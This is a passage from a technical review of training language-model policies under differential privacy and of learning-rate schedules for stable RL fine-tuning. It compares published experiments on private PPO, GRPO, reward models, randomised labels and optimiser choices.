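Rio and colleagues used the formulas directly only in a small problem with six states, where the Fisher version did slightly better than the plain one. For larger tasks they tuned S by hand. Their algorithm trains a separate copy of the policy on each user's data for several passes, clips each copy's total change to length S, averages the changes from eight users and adds noise. The number of passes doesn't affect ε, so the algorithm isn't limited to one pass, as Wu and colleagues' was. For a language model, however, training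 a separate copy for every prompt would take a lot of computation.

The table shows average final scores over at least ten seeds. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | PPO without privacy | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493 | 496 (z = 1) | 376 (z = 3) |
| Acrobot | −82 | −83 (z = 1) | −90 (z = 3) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,106 | 1,549 (z = 0.05) | 1,328 (z = 0.1) |
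| Hopper | 2,208 | 645 (z = 0.05) | 809 (z = 0.1) |
| Insulin dosing, fixed meals | 79 | 110 (z = 0.1) | 17 (z = 0.5) |
| Insulin dosing, varied meals | 100 | 21 (z = 0.1) | −25 (z = 0.5) |

Privacy noise barely lowered scores on the two simplest tasks at z = 1. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the private policies scored only 29% and 37% as high as the ordinary ones. Rio and colleagues describe the effect on insulin dosing as limited, but that is hard to reconcile with the results for varied meals.

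The noise ratio doesn't explain this pattern. Assuming the policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, the ratio was about 8.5 on CartPole at z = 1, where the score didn't drop, and about 0.4 on Hopper at z = 0.05. Hopper also scored slightly higher with more noise, though the confidence intervals overlap. Something other than the amount of noise probably limited Hopper's score, perhaps the clipping of each user's update or the task's sensitivity to small control errors. These are final scores, so they don't distinguish a policy that never learned from one that learned and then collapsed.

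Rio and colleagues also found that PPO no longer needed ratio clipping once they clipped each user's update. This fits their argument, but they give no figures for the comparison.

Their last test used a film-review task like Wu and colleagues', with a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The private version still reached high rewards, but with z = 0.01. Their formula for the privacy budget is

ε = (1 + 2√2 · k · z) / (2z²)

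where k depends on δ and is about 3.18 for δ = 10⁻⁵. At z = 0.01 this gives ε ≈ 5,450, which is no meaningful protection. The same formula gives 290 and 95 for the two Hopper settings. For insulin dosing, the paper states values of about 38 and 8, while the formula gives 95 and 11.

The language-model test isn't a demanding test of stability either, because with 256 records per update, the noise would have less than half the norm of the largest clipped signal.

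The privacy argument also has a gap that affects what these tests show about PPO. Rio and colleagues add no noise to the critic, arguing that an attacker sees only the policy. But a critic trained on one user's data helps set the advantages for later users, so removing that user could change many later updates. Making the critic private too would probably require adding noise to it, and its errors could then feed back into the policy.

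### Private GRPO with the reward switched off

Zhao and colleagues ran the most informative test so far, though with verifiable rewards instead of human feedback. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of maths problems, MATH and GSM8K, and on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The main runs used ε = 8.

GRPO makes it harder to decide what counts as one record. The eight responses to a prompt share a mean and a standard deviation, so changing one reward changes all eight advantages. If the trainer clipped each response's gradient to C separately, removing the prompt could change the sum by 8C, and the noise would have to be eight times larger. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the eight responses into one gradient and clip it once. Removing a prompt then changes the sum by at most C, however many responses it has. GRPO's normalisation doesn't raise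 this limit, because it uses only the rewards for that prompt.

They trained 4.6 million LoRA weights with an average of 128 prompts per step. The noise was 8.1 times as long as the largest possible clipped signal on MATH and 8.7 times as long on the other two datasets. To isolate the noise's effect, they ran a control that set every advantage to zero and kept everything else, including the sampling, gradient clipping, noise and KL penalty. The table shows the starting model's accuracy in per cent and the change from it in percentage points.

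| | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 | 70.7 | 66.7 |
| Control without a reward signal | −0.14 | +0.36 | +0.45 |
| Private GRPO | +2.51 | +3.60 | +4.71 |
| GRPO without privacy | +2.96 | +4.02 | +10.52 |
| Share of the non-private gain kept | 85% | 90% | 45% |

The noise-only control stayed at the starting model's accuracy after 50 steps on MATH and 100 on GSM8K. The experiment could detect changes of roughly 0.7 points on MATH and 1.3 on GSM8K, so the noise alone did no detectable damage over that period. The rewarded runs beat the control in all four seeds on both datasets, so the policy was learning from a signal much smaller than the noise.

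Averaging over steps helps explain why the noise-to-signal ratio for one step can look much worse than the outcome. Random movements partly cancel, so T steps of noise move the weights only about √T times as far as one step, while T steps of a steady signal move them T times as far. If the signal had stayed at its maximum length and kept its direction, the noise would have moved the weights only about 1.1 times as far as the signal after 50 steps on MATH. The real signal was surely weaker and less steady than that.

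The 85% and 90% figures for how much of the gain survived are rough, because the non-private maths runs were single earlier runs with more LoRA weights, a lower learning rate and many more updates. On MATH, about half of the private run's gain came from putting answers in the required format. When Zhao and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers in other formats, the gain fell from 2.51 to 1.26 points. They didn't rescore the non-private run this way.

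The CommonsenseQA comparison is cleaner because the non-private run differed only in having no noise or gradient clipping. The non-private run finished 5.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 7.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest that noise shortens each useful step, which matters more when a task leaves more to learn. They didn't test this explanation separately, and removing gradient clipping could account for some of the difference.

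Tightening ε from 8 to 1 on MATH doubled the noise multiplier and raised the ratio to about 17. Accuracy fell by 0.57 points, with an interval from a 1.19-point loss to a 0.06-point gain.

Lowering the noise ratio did not help much either. In two further settings, Zhao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt instead of eight. Using 512 prompts per step rather than 128 cut the noise ratio from 8.1 to 2.9, but the 512-prompt setting finished 0.98 points below the main setting and the 128-prompt setting finished 0.96 below. Privacy noise therefore doesn't seem to have been the main limit on MATH.

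Halving the clipping norm C changed accuracy by −0.30 points and doubling it by −0.03, both within the margin of error. This is expected with AdamW when noise dominates, because the noise and the running average by which AdamW divides each step both grow in proportion to C.

Most surprisingly, GSM8K runs that kept the private settings but removed the noise gained less on average than ordinary private runs. Two ordinary private runs gained an average of 3.30 points. Two runs with gradient clipping but no noise averaged a gain of 2.27, and two with neither averaged 0.80, ending at 74.0% and 69.1%. Another run with neither, at a lower learning rate, reached 74.3% at step 25 but fell to 60.1% by step 100, ten points below the starting model.

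That run shows the clearest collapse in the study, and it had no privacy noise. The confidence intervals of the first three groups overlap, so the results don't establish that noise improves training. The private settings were chosen with noise present. Under AdamW, noise at a ratio of 8 cuts the useful part of each step to about an eighth, so a learning rate that suits private training may be far too high without noise. The noise-free models also showed signs of trouble on a separate set of word problems, where 8.5% to 12.3% of their responses ran to the length limit, compared with at most 0.8% for the starting model and the private models.

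Private training can still leave a model less accurate than it was at the start. In a pilot, private supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 29.4% at the highest learning rate. When the model was fine-tuned on its own correct answers with the same noise and learning rate, accuracy was 50.6%, so the drop depended on what the model was learning and not just on the noise.

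### The optimiser changes the kind of harm

Plain gradient descent and Adam respond differently when noise increases. *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2026) compared DP-SGD, a private version of Adam (DP-Adam), and DP-SignSGD. DP-SignSGD is a simpler stand-in for Adam because it uses only the sign of each weight's noisy gradient and moves every weight by the same distance.

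In one analysis, the settings are tuned at one value of ε and kept fixed as ε changes. A smaller ε, which means stricter privacy, then doesn't slow DP-SGD but raises its final error in proportion to 1/ε². DP-SignSGD's learning speed falls in proportion to ε, and its final error rises in proportion to 1/ε. If ε falls from 8 to 1, the error from privacy noise rises 64-fold for DP-SGD and eightfold for DP-SignSGD, which also learns an eighth as fast as before.

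Experiments on text classification matched this pattern. DP-SGD diverged when ε was too small, while DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam only learned more slowly, because extra noise lengthens DP-SGD's steps but can only flip the direction of a sign-based step. When Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues retuned the learning rate and clipping norm for each ε, all three methods performed about equally well. DP-SGD had therefore diverged because its learning rate was too high for the noise.

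This is the most direct evidence on collapse and slowing, but it comes from logistic regression on fixed datasets. The loss there is convex and, unlike in RLHF, a bad step doesn't change the data used in later steps.

**Bias in Adam's running average.** Privacy noise affects Adam in a way that ordinary gradient noise need not, because it has the same size for every weight. Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2023), in *DP-AdamBC*, show that it adds a constant to Adam's running average v of squared gradients:

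average of v = average of ḡ² + Φ, with Φ = (σC/B)²

Here ḡ is one weight's average clipped gradient before noise is added. The running average of the gradient itself has no such bias, because the noise has mean zero.

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.3 times the noise's standard deviation, and another has a steady gradient of 3 times that standard deviation. Without noise, Adam would move both by about η per step. With noise, it moves the first by 0.29η and the second by 0.95η on average. If Φ is much larger than every squared gradient, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number, √Φ, so it no longer adapts to each weight and behaves like DP-SGD with momentum. Tang and colleagues confirmed this on a text-classification task, where the two algorithms had almost identical training curves after their learning rates were matched.

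Zhao and colleagues' runs were probably in this regime, since Φ on MATH was about 66 times the largest possible average squared signal per weight. This is consistent with the finding that Adam avoids divergence, because the constant √Φ grows with the noise and automatically lowers Adam's effective learning rate, an adjustment DP-SGD lacks.

The correction, which Chen and colleagues' DP-AdamW also attempts, is to subtract Φ from v before dividing:

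step = η m / √( max(v − Φ, γ′) )

where m is Adam's running average of gradients and γ′ is a small positive floor. The trainer knows σ, C and B, so this has no privacy cost. Tang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 3.5 percentage points over DP-Adam on image, text and graph classification. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) notes that the correction can also work alongside a method that adjusts the clipping norm during training.

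Subtracting Φ to correct this bias may backfire. Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025), in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, call the aim of removing the bias misguided. The estimate of v is noisy even when its average is correct. When Φ is large and there are many weights, v − Φ is negative for a constant fraction of them.

At the noise level of the MATH runs, about half of the corrected values would be negative after 50 steps, and the floor γ′ would then determine the step size for those weights. If γ′ were too small, Adam would take very long steps in directions that are almost entirely noise. A correction meant to speed up learning could therefore remove the damping that kept training stable.

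Ganesh and colleagues tested several private versions of Adam by training TinyBERT, a language model with a few million trainable weights, to predict tokens. Most did worse than plain DP-Adam. The best was "scale-then-privatize", which divides each weight's gradient by √v before clipping and adding noise, then multiplies the result by √v. Weights with small gradients then receive less noise, so Adam can still distinguish them. TinyBERT has about as many trainable weights as the LoRA set-up that Zhao and colleagues used, so these results seem relevant there. However, none of these optimiser comparisons involved reinforcement learning.

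### Why slowing is more likely, and when collapse could still happen

Slower learning is the better explanation for most of these results. The noise-only control didn't degrade, doubling the noise lowered the MATH score by at most about a point, and the worst fall in a GRPO run happened without noise. Hopper and the summarisation models at ε = 1 are the strongest evidence that noise damages training. But neither is known to have improved before falling, and a noisy reward model may have been responsible in the summarisation runs.

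The main weakness is that the runs were short. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 50 or 100 updates, while several of the collapses described earlier came only after hundreds or thousands. They also took one gradient step per batch, so the probability ratio was always 1 when they computed the gradient. Their runs couldn't have shown the failures that begin when a policy takes many steps on old responses.

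Noise can do more indirect harm in a longer run. Under the Fisher approximation, the noise in each plain gradient step adds about (η²/2)(σC/B)² · tr F to the KL divergence between the old and new policies, without raising the expected reward to first order. The policy drifts in random directions, and the KL penalty has to counteract the drift. If the noise also lowers entropy, as in Huang and colleagues' analysis of sampling noise, the policy could gradually stop producing responses that would be useful later in training. Both effects may take more than 100 steps to appear.

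Larger models could tolerate privacy noise better or worse. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the models Wu and colleagues trained with private PPO at their strictest setting were even smaller. A larger model usually has more LoRA weights and therefore a longer noise vector, but the policy may be sensitive to only a small share of those directions. A larger model may also have more to learn from the reward, as on CommonsenseQA, where privacy hurt performance the most.

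RLHF with PPO adds two risks that the GRPO experiments avoided. Privacy noise in the critic could bias the advantages, and the policy could exploit consistent errors in the reward model. At best, privacy noise in the policy's gradient slows this exploitation.

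## Can the privacy noise be moved from the policy to the reward?

A developer can keep privacy noise out of PPO's gradients by protecting the preference data earlier, when training the reward model. Ordinary PPO then optimises the policy against the private reward model. This preserves privacy if PPO uses only public prompts. Each policy update is less noisy, but the noise in the reward model becomes a fixed error in the scores that PPO can exploit.

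### When the policy needs no noise

Because of post-processing, a policy trained against a private reward model has the same ε as the reward model, however long training lasts, as long as training doesn't use the private data again. The developer can again make several passes over each batch, normalise rewards across responses and run as many trials as needed. But choosing β or a stopping point with held-out private preferences would use private data again and break the guarantee.

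The guarantee also fails if PPO's prompts are private. He and Zhou (2025) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* that the data in this kind of training are the prompts, since the policy writes the responses itself. A prompt about someone's illness affects the gradient of every batch that contains it, and a private reward model doesn't hide this effect. He and Zhou cite an attack showing that ordinary GRPO leaks information about its training data. Wu, Inan and colleagues treated their PPO prompts as private, so they needed noise in both stages.

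### A reward model with bounded gradients

Cho and Sun argue that reward models suit private training better than policies do. A policy's gradient contains ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and π can be arbitrarily close to zero, so they see no natural limit on its length. Gradient clipping then has to impose one, which can change the average direction. For the reward model, they freeze a language model and train only a linear layer on its final features φ(x, y):

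r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

The gradient for one comparison is the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If no feature vector is longer than L, no gradient is longer than 2L, so clipping at C = 2L does not change any gradient.

This bound comes more from freezing the features than from modelling rewards. A small π doesn't by itself make the gradient of log π large, because ∇π usually shrinks too. In the earlier two-response example, the slope of log π(A) is one minus A's probability, which never exceeds 1. He and Zhou assume a bounded gradient, and their formula for policies with frozen features also implies a limit of 2L. Training every layer removes the guarantee for both policies and reward models.

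With d features and n comparisons, Cho and Sun prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best KL-regularised policy by at most about

d/(βn) + d/(βn²ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it drops below the first once n exceeds 1/ε². At ε = 1 that would be a single comparison, so the omitted factors clearly matter. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the logarithms in the proof multiply the privacy term by about 3,900. Cho and Sun also show that no private method can improve on these rates once n is well above d/ε. The result assumes that the true reward is linear in the frozen features and that the developer can sample from the exact optimal policy, so it doesn't cover errors made by PPO.

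Simulations with seven features and ε = 1 compared this approach with private DPO and the simplified PPO-like method. The table shows how many of 30 runs ended with a policy that was worse than the reference policy after the KL penalty was subtracted.

| KL weight β | Comparisons | Private reward model only | PPO-like | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7% | 47% | 100% |
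| 1 | 100 | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

With β = 2 and 1,000 comparisons, the average shortfall was 0.024 for the private reward model, 0.059 for the PPO-like method and 0.270 for DPO. With β = 0.5 and 100 comparisons, DPO had the smaller shortfall, 0.176 against 0.323. A weak KL penalty lets the policy follow the reward model's errors further, and those errors are large with so few comparisons.

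The baselines might have done better with a smaller C. Raising C made both of them worse, which Cho and Sun take as evidence that tuning it wouldn't fix them, but the smallest value they tried was L.

Their language-model test is less informative. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, the private reward model scored the preferred response higher 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. The private policies found the preferred response more probable on 52% to 53% of the same pairs, but assigning a higher probability is different from assigning a higher reward, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The reward model also had only 2,049 trainable weights, compared with 102,400 for the policies, which makes its noise vector about seven times shorter at the same σ.

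Cho and Sun use best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the unchanged reference model and returns the one with the highest private reward. In their one example, a user asks for a chief executive's phone number. The selected answer was an invented number with two or four candidates and a refusal with eight or more. Because best-of-N sampling doesn't update any weights, the example can't show whether PPO would be stable with the same reward model.

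### Randomly flipped labels

If only the annotators' choices are sensitive, developers can protect the labels directly. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, treat the prompts and responses as public and use randomised response, which flips each label with probability

1 / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is 1/3.72, or 27%. A recorded preference for A is then 0.73/0.27 = 2.7 times as likely if the annotator preferred A than if they preferred B, which is the maximum ratio, e^ε, allowed by the definition. Annotators can flip their own labels before sending them, so the developer never sees the true ones. Reward-model training then needs no gradient clipping or gradient noise and can reuse the labels freely.

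Random flips shrink the differences between scores, but here the developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A. At ε = 1, each label is flipped with probability 0.269, so about 68.5% of the recorded labels favour A. The developer can recover the 90% by calculating (0.685 − 0.269)/(0.731 − 0.269). Chowdhury and colleagues build a similar correction into the reward model's loss. This correction removes the bias but leaves the extra variance.

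Local flipping adds more error than letting a trusted developer see the labels and add noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error falls as 1/√n with local flipping and as 1/n with a trusted developer, where n is the number of labels. Halving the extra error therefore takes four times as many labels with local flipping and twice as many with a trusted developer.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) tested PPO with flipped labels in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. They show that flipping reduces the effective sample size from n to n · [(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)]². They trained a reward model on 38,821 flipped preference pairs, then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a KL weight of 0.1 and no gradient noise. PPO made three passes over each batch, which private PPO normally avoids.

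| Method | Labels flipped | Effective sample | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 0.538 |
| Private reward model, ε = 0.1 | 47.5% | 97 | 0.530 |
| Private reward model, ε = 0.5 | 37.8% | 2,300 | 0.554 |
| Private reward model, ε = 2 | 11.9% | 22,500 | 0.607 |
| DPO without privacy | 0% | 38,821 | 0.704 |

Only the result at ε = 2 is clearly better than the starting model. If the test used all 2,313 held-out pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gain at ε = 0.5 could be chance. Wu, Thareja and colleagues don't report results for their method without privacy, so the gap to DPO doesn't show how much privacy reduces performance. The training losses levelled off smoothly at every ε, even at ε = 0.1, where the policy ended no better than it started.

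The privacy guarantee may not cover the final policy. The team first fine-tuned the model on 38,821 preferred responses, which is exactly the number of training pairs. If these responses came from the same pairs, the starting model had already learned from the true labels.

### Several labels from one person

To protect all m of a user's labels, rather than just one, randomised response has to flip each label as though its budget were ε/m. Suppose 1,800 users each give one label and ε = 3. The flip rate is 4.7%, and the labels are about as informative as 1,475 unflipped ones. If each user gives 50 labels, the flip rate rises to 48.5%, and all 90,000 labels together are only about as informative as 81 unflipped ones, so collecting more data from each person makes the reward model worse.

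*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proposes averaging the gradients from each user's m labels before adding noise. If users have similar preferences, their averages differ by only about 1/√m, so with more labels per user the method can add less noise than ordinary clipping requires. Before adding noise, it privately checks that most averages are close together, stops if they aren't, and drops outliers. The theory assumes that one reward function describes everyone. In practice, the outliers could include people with unusual tastes, whose preferences would then count for less.

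The paper tested this on summaries, with 50 labels from each of 1,800 users and GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 8, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the method beat its supervised starting point 63% of the time. At ε = 3, it did so only 39% of the time, and every other private method also fell below 50%. The noisier reward model is the likely cause, since the same set-up worked at ε = 8. This is some of the best evidence that privacy noise in the reward can make a policy worse even when none is added to PPO's gradients. It also makes the reward model a more plausible cause of the drops that Wu, Inan and colleagues saw at ε = 1.

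### How many private prompts would a policy need?

When the prompts are private, the policy's gradients still need noise. He and Zhou analyse a plain policy gradient that uses each prompt in only one iteration, so the whole run has the same ε as a single step. For a policy with d weights, the number of prompts needed to bring the gradient's length down to ω grows as

1/ω⁴ + √d/(ω³ε)

The first term applies even without privacy. He and Zhou conclude that the cost of privacy is often of lower order, which is true for fixed d and ε as ω approaches zero, but not at realistic sizes for a language model. With 147,000 LoRA weights, ε = 1 and ω = 0.1, the first term is 10,000 and the privacy term is 383,000. The privacy term is smaller than the first term only beyond about 20 billion prompts.

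These figures leave out constants and treat noise as equally harmful in every direction, so they probably overstate how much the noise harms training. Zhao and colleagues' private GRPO runs, with 4.6 million weights, learned from far fewer prompts. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a policy that almost never produces the better response also has a gradient close to zero.

He and Zhou tested only CartPole, with three seeds. At ε = 5, the average final score for plain policy gradient fell from 334 to 190. The score for natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step with the Fisher information matrix, fell only from 493 to 479. At ε = 3, plain policy gradient scored 144 and natural policy gradient scored 401. The choice of update method can therefore matter as much as ε, at least on an easy task.

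### Fixed errors in the reward

Privacy noise in PPO's gradients partly cancels over a run, but noise in a finished reward model acts like any other fixed scoring error.

Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but privacy noise adds normally distributed errors to their scores, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The optimal policy under the KL penalty favours the overrated responses and raises the average score by 0.3²/β. With β = 0.1, the score rises by 0.9 and the KL divergence reaches 4.5, although quality hasn't changed. Doubling β halves the false gain to 0.45 and cuts the divergence to about 1.1, but the reward curve would look healthy in both runs.

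A stronger KL penalty is therefore the simplest protection, but it also limits real improvement. In their theory, Wu, Thareja and colleagues instead use pessimism, subtracting more from a response's score when the comparison data provide little evidence about it. The subtraction also grows as ε shrinks.

Disagreement between reward models could also help, because separate private training runs would have different noise, but each extra run on the same data uses more of the privacy budget. With randomised response, training extra reward models uses no more of the budget, but models trained on the same flipped labels would share many errors.

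Best-of-N also limits the damage, because it caps how much more likely any response can become. With N = 32, no response can become more than 32 times as likely as it was under the reference model, however much too high its reward score is. However, it requires generating 32 responses for every answer.

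## How are the learning rate and its schedule chosen?

Trainers usually start from a learning rate that worked in a similar run and adjust it by trial and error. The formula for the best step size is of little help because it requires the curvature and the gradient noise, which few trainers measure and which change during training. A schedule raises or lowers the rate during the run. Deciding when to lower it is the hardest part, because nobody knows in advance when a run will become unstable.

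### What each schedule is meant to prevent

In the table, t is the current step, T is the planned number of steps, and η_max and η_min are the highest and lowest learning rates.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | η_max throughout | Learning too slowly late in the run | Noise keeps moving the policy at full strength |
| Linear warm-up | η_max · t/T_w for the first T_w steps | Oversized first steps | No effect on later failures |
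| Linear decay | Falls in a straight line to η_min | Error that noise leaves at the end | Requires a choice of T in advance |
| Cosine decay | η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)) | The same, without abrupt changes | Requires a choice of T in advance |
| Warm-up, stable, decay | Constant, then a fast fall over the last 10–20% of steps | The same, with more time at full speed | The run may collapse before the decay starts |
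| Triggered decay | Falls after a warning sign | Collapse at an unpredictable time | Depends on a reliable sign |

Without warm-up, Adam's first step in a noisy run is about four times as long as later ones and goes in a nearly random direction. Adam has seen only one gradient at that point and divides it by its own size, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, even if the gradient is almost all noise. Later, Adam averages about ten recent gradients and the noise partly cancels, so a typical move is only about a quarter of the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that one unusually large early gradient can distort Adam's running average of squared gradients, and it suggests warming up for 3–10% of the steps in fine-tuning.

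Researchers agree less about how to decay the learning rate. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of training before the fine-tuning stage, calls the usual choice of linear or cosine decay largely heuristic. Some studies it covers found that linear decay works better, while another found that the shape of the decay hardly matters.

For reinforcement learning, the bigger problem is choosing T, the planned number of steps. Suppose a run would collapse near step 300 at a constant learning rate. At that step, a cosine schedule with a floor of 10% is still at 81% of its peak rate if T is 1,000, and at 98% if T is 3,000. Either schedule could therefore fail in almost the same way as a constant rate.

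### Decay timed by response length

Yaxiang Zhang, Yingru Li and colleagues proposed a schedule that doesn't need T. They published it as a blog post in December 2025 and as a paper, *Beyond Precision*, in February 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Each batch had 64 problems with 16 responses each, and they took one gradient step per batch, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty.

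With a constant learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed at around step 300. The gradient norm rose sharply at the same time, as did the mismatch between the generating and training programs, which Zhang, Li and colleagues measured as the average difference in log-probability for whole responses. They argue that the true gradient should shrink as the model learns, so a growing norm must mean growing noise. That is plausible, but the norm could also grow because the policy has moved to a region where the reward changes more steeply.

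Changing the learning rate gave better evidence. At a constant 10⁻⁷, training was stable and the mismatch stayed small. If rounding errors alone determined the mismatch, the learning rate should have made no difference. The team points out that this run didn't look like a slower version of the run at ten times the rate, as it might have if the lower rate had only postponed the collapse to around step 3,000. The slower run's accuracy rose suddenly at around step 1,500, whereas the faster run had improved evenly.

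A learning rate of 10⁻⁷ slows early training unnecessarily, since training is stable then anyway. The proposed schedule starts at 10⁻⁶ and halves the rate at regular intervals, called decay periods, until it reaches 10⁻⁷. The trainer sets the length of the decay period based on response length. The average response in both models grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, well before accuracy fell.

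| Model | Length surge | Decay periods tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125, 204, 250 | 125 and 204 were stable, with 204 slightly better; 250 only delayed the collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 100, 160, 204 | 160 was best; accuracy on competition problems declined with 204 |

The best halving periods were about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurred. Since the first halving comes after the surge, a trainer can set the period during the run. The factor comes from two models in one family, with three settings each, and the paper reports no repeat seeds. Decaying the learning rate early did little harm in either model, so a cautious trainer can use a smaller factor.

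Longer responses may make training less stable because they allow larger gradient errors. *Beyond Precision* proves that the mismatch causes a gradient error of at most 2BΔT², where T is the response length, Δ bounds the mismatch in one token's probabilities, and B bounds the norm of one token's log-probability gradient. Tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, because small differences accumulate over the response and the gradient adds up the errors from every token. The actual error may grow more slowly. The surge in length also came about 200 steps before the collapse, so length alone didn't cause it. The paper suggests that the weights take time to drift into a region where rounding errors matter more.

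Decay seems to do more than postpone a collapse by spreading the same training over more steps. If each step at the full learning rate counts as one unit of training, the smaller model's constant-rate run collapsed after about 300 units. The run with a decay period of 204 steps passed 300 units at step 396 and would reach about 600 by step 3,000. The December version of *Beyond Precision* reports that decay kept the mismatch down until nearly step 3,000.

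The harm from gradient noise grows with the square of the learning rate, so the sum of squared rates may be a better measure. By this measure, the constant run collapsed at 300, while the run with a period of 204 would have reached only 293 by step 3,000. The run with a period of 250, which collapsed, passed 300 at step 450. This is consistent with accumulated noise causing the collapse, but it may be a coincidence. The December version puts the drop in accuracy at steps 350 to 400, which makes the fit much worse if used as the threshold.

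The number of passes through the data is a poor guide to when the learning rate should fall. On the full data, one pass took 204 steps, and accuracy fell after fewer than two passes. According to the December text of *Beyond Precision*, when the team used only a quarter of the problems, a pass took about 51 steps and accuracy fell at around step 500 on one test and step 600 on another, after ten or more passes. With 2.5% of the problems, the model was still improving after 300 steps, or about 60 passes.

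**Comparison with other remedies.** Most of the importance-sampling corrections the team tried delayed the collapse but made it more severe. One that failed was a token-level correction that discards tokens with extreme ratios, but training was stable when the team added the schedule. Capping the ratios instead prevented the collapse without the schedule, and adding the schedule still raised accuracy. Training in FP16 collapsed much as it did in bfloat16, and the same schedule fixed it. The FP16 collapse conflicts with the earlier test on 1,460 problems, where FP16 was enough. The two tests used different models and data, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

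The paper does not compare its schedule with linear or cosine decay, the obvious alternatives. Its version of the expected-gain inequality also shows a limit to what any decay can do. If the gradient estimate has a bias b, the gain includes the term η(1 − Lη) g·b, where g is the true gradient and L the curvature. Halving a small learning rate cuts the harm from variance to a quarter, but it only roughly halves the harm from bias, and it roughly halves the progress too. If b points against g and is longer than g, every learning rate makes the policy worse on average.

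### An outside test and the case of human feedback

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, tested learning-rate decay while generating responses with 8-bit numbers, which made the mismatch much larger. Decay raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.9% to 52.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. But both runs later degraded, so decay didn't make training stable.

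Their method checks each update on validation problems and undoes it if the generating program seems unlikely to reproduce the improvement. It scored 66.7% and 54.0%, and training stayed stable. As a control, they undid 67% of updates at random. Training still collapsed, although the targeted check had undone only 53.5% over the same period. Making fewer updates therefore appears not to be enough to prevent collapse under a severe mismatch. The comparison favours the team's own method, which also has to generate extra responses after every update.

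None of these studies tested the length trigger with human feedback, where it may help less for two reasons. First, longer responses can mean that the policy is exploiting a reward model that overrates length, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues found. A lower learning rate would then only slow the over-optimisation. Second, responses in RLHF may be much shorter. At 500 tokens instead of 4,000, the limit on the mismatch error is 64 times smaller, so collapse from this error should be less of a risk.

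### Larger batches instead of decay

Increasing the batch size late in training reduces gradient noise without reducing the progress made per step. Under plain gradient ascent, doubling the batch reduces the error that noise leaves near an optimum about as much as halving the learning rate does. Under Adam, the square-root rule implies that the batch has to be four times as large to have the same effect as halving the learning rate.

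Using a larger batch instead of a lower learning rate quickly requires a lot of compute. To match the drop in learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ in *Beyond Precision*, the batch would have to grow a hundredfold, from 64 problems to 6,400, or about 100,000 responses per step. The square-root rule stopped working at 16,384 responses in Li, Wang and colleagues' runs, so starting from 1,024 responses, a larger batch could replace one halving of the learning rate, or perhaps two.

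Lambert notes that PPO's ratio clipping ties the batch size to the effective step size, so changing the learning rate can't fully compensate for a different batch size. When noise is the problem, a larger batch has the advantage of keeping learning fast.

### Learning rates in published runs

| Run | Model and method | Weights trained | Batch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, typical range | PPO with human feedback | – | 256–1,024 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
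| Zheng, Dou and colleagues | 7B, PPO | All | 32 responses | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B, PPO | All | 512 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Lin and colleagues | 3B, PPO | LoRA | – | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Beyond Precision* | 4B and 8B, RLOO advantages | – | 64 prompts, 16 responses each | 1 × 10⁻⁶, halved down to 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Wu and colleagues, no privacy | GPT-2, Medium and Large, PPO | LoRA, rank 4 | 16 responses | 1.4 × 10⁻³, 1.4 × 10⁻³ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
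| Wu and colleagues, private | GPT-2, Medium and Large, PPO | LoRA, rank 4 | 256 responses | 3 × 10⁻³, 1 × 10⁻³ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
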